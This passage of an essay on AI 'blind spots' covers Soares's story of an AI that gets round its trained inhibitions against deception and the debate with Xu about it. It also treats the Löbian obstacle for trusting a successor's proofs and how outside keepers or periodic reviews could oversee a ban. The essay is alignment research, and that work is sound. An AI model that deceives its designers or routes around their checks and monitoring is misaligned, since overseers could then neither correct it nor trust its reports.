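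Soares saw two ways out. Designers could arrange things so that deception would not help, and the AI could then consider it freely without harm. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its thoughts into the conclusion that deception helps, which he thought possible, but only with a much better understanding of its mind than people tend to assume. For Ann and Cal, the first option could mean giving each of them an heirloom, which would remove the second premise of the argument for removal because no task would depend on who is older.

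Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, thought that most people working on the problem wanted to train an AI to report its own reasoning faithfully, not simply to penalise deception. He also saw the story as being about an AI that fails to understand the consequences of its actions. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major laboratories who proposed simple penalties, and that the AI in such cases understands its reasoning well enough but doesn't care to report it. Xu then asked why the AI would use an abstract graph to get round its inhibitions when something more mundane might work. Soares called this a fair question but did not answer it.

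*Thoughts on Solving Deep Deception*, a later forum post, agrees that a system can mislead people without ever asking how to deceive them. In an experiment it describes, simulated organisms under pressure to replicate misled the researcher. Watching for the specific unwanted result and shutting it down as it began eventually worked. This is encouraging for designers who can recognise the result, but if a reasoner does not disclose a conclusion, there may be nothing to watch for.

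Soares calls his story fanciful, and it is an illustration, not evidence that any system behaves this way. The AI in the story never agreed to its inhibitions, and it investigates the interruptions because it takes them for a malfunction. A reasoner that endorsed its blind spot could record that the interruptions are deliberate, so that its monitoring processes would not try to repair them. The story is therefore a better argument against blind spots that designers train into a system than against those the system wants to keep.

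### Trusting a successor's proofs

Even an agent that wants its successors to keep the blind spot may have trouble establishing that they will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related difficulty in 2013 and called it the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb. It concerns an agent that acts only when it has proved, in some formal theory T, that the action is acceptable:

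1. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory.
2. It can't foresee each action that the successor will take, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves acceptable really is acceptable.
3. To get this guarantee, it would have to prove in T, for each relevant statement φ, that if T proves φ, then φ is true.
4. Löb's theorem states that a theory like T can prove this about φ only if it can already prove φ itself.
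5. T could therefore vouch for all its proofs in advance only if it proved every statement in question, including false ones.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor could only approve one with a still weaker theory, and so on. Later work looked for ways around this. For example, the logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues learn in the long run to trust their own later credences.

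The obstacle affects a blind spot if the successor is supposed to decide by proof which lines of thought are safe, because the agent then has to trust the successor's proofs. It matters less if the blind spot is a simple block in the code, such as one that prevents the successor from opening both Ann's file and Cal's file for the same task. The agent can check that block directly, without trusting the successor's reasoning in general.

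The obstacle differs from a blind spot because an agent that meets it wants a proof and can't have one. Löb's theorem imposes this limit on every consistent theory of this kind. A restrained reasoner, by contrast, could prove in one line that Ann is older than Cal, but declines to. It could remove that restraint by rewriting its own code, though Löb's theorem would still apply.

### Reviewing a blind spot without looking into it

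A blind spot that once made sense may become harmful when circumstances change. An agent can check much of this without answering the forbidden question. It can count the tasks it has refused, assess what was lost by refusing them, and ask whether the original reason still holds. Suppose it avoids learning whether Ann or Cal is older because it has to treat them equally and doesn't trust itself to do so if it knows. It can ask whether it still has that duty and still distrusts itself, since neither answer depends on who is older.

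Some reasons for the ban do depend on the answer. If the ban was meant to avoid exposing a lie that Ann may have told about her age, the agent can't tell whether there is anything to protect without working out who is older. It could ask, "If Ann is older, should I know? If Cal is older, should I know?" If both verdicts are the same, the review is finished; otherwise, somebody has to work out who is older. Even asking these questions is risky for an agent that has all four facts, so it would do better to run the review with the names and birth years removed.

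*Commitment* avoids the need for review by making the blind spot hard to undo. The agent could destroy its only copy of the facts about Cal, or have somebody permanently lock the relevant code. A later self with different preferences then couldn't easily remove the blind spot, but neither could one that had noticed a mistake. And if the answer would still serve the agent's goals, the agent will keep looking for other ways to get it, such as asking Cal.

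An *outside keeper* can look at the answer when the agent can't. A person who knows that Ann is older can judge whether the ban still does any good and lift it if not. But if the keeper lifts the ban whenever the answer is harmless, the keeper's decisions can give away the secret, as a database's refusals can. Keepers can also be overwhelmed by requests. *Behaviorist genie* imagines an AI that asks once a second for permission to model people in some new area. If each of those 86,400 daily requests took a minute to judge, the work would occupy 180 people on eight-hour shifts without a break.

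With *periodic review*, the agent reconsiders the ban at set times. It can then correct mistakes without a keeper, but every review brings the forbidden question to mind again, and the risk adds up as it does with repeated questions about Ben. If each review had a 0.1% chance of a slip, the chance of at least one slip over ten years would be about 41% with weekly reviews and about 1% with yearly ones. Reviews also give an agent whose goals have shifted regular chances to talk itself out of the ban.

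For most purposes, it is probably best to have an outside keeper review the ban at long, fixed intervals without giving reasons. The agent then never has to reopen the question, and the keeper can still correct a mistake. But the keeper has to know the answer or be free to work it out, so this won't work for an agent that wants nobody to derive the answer.
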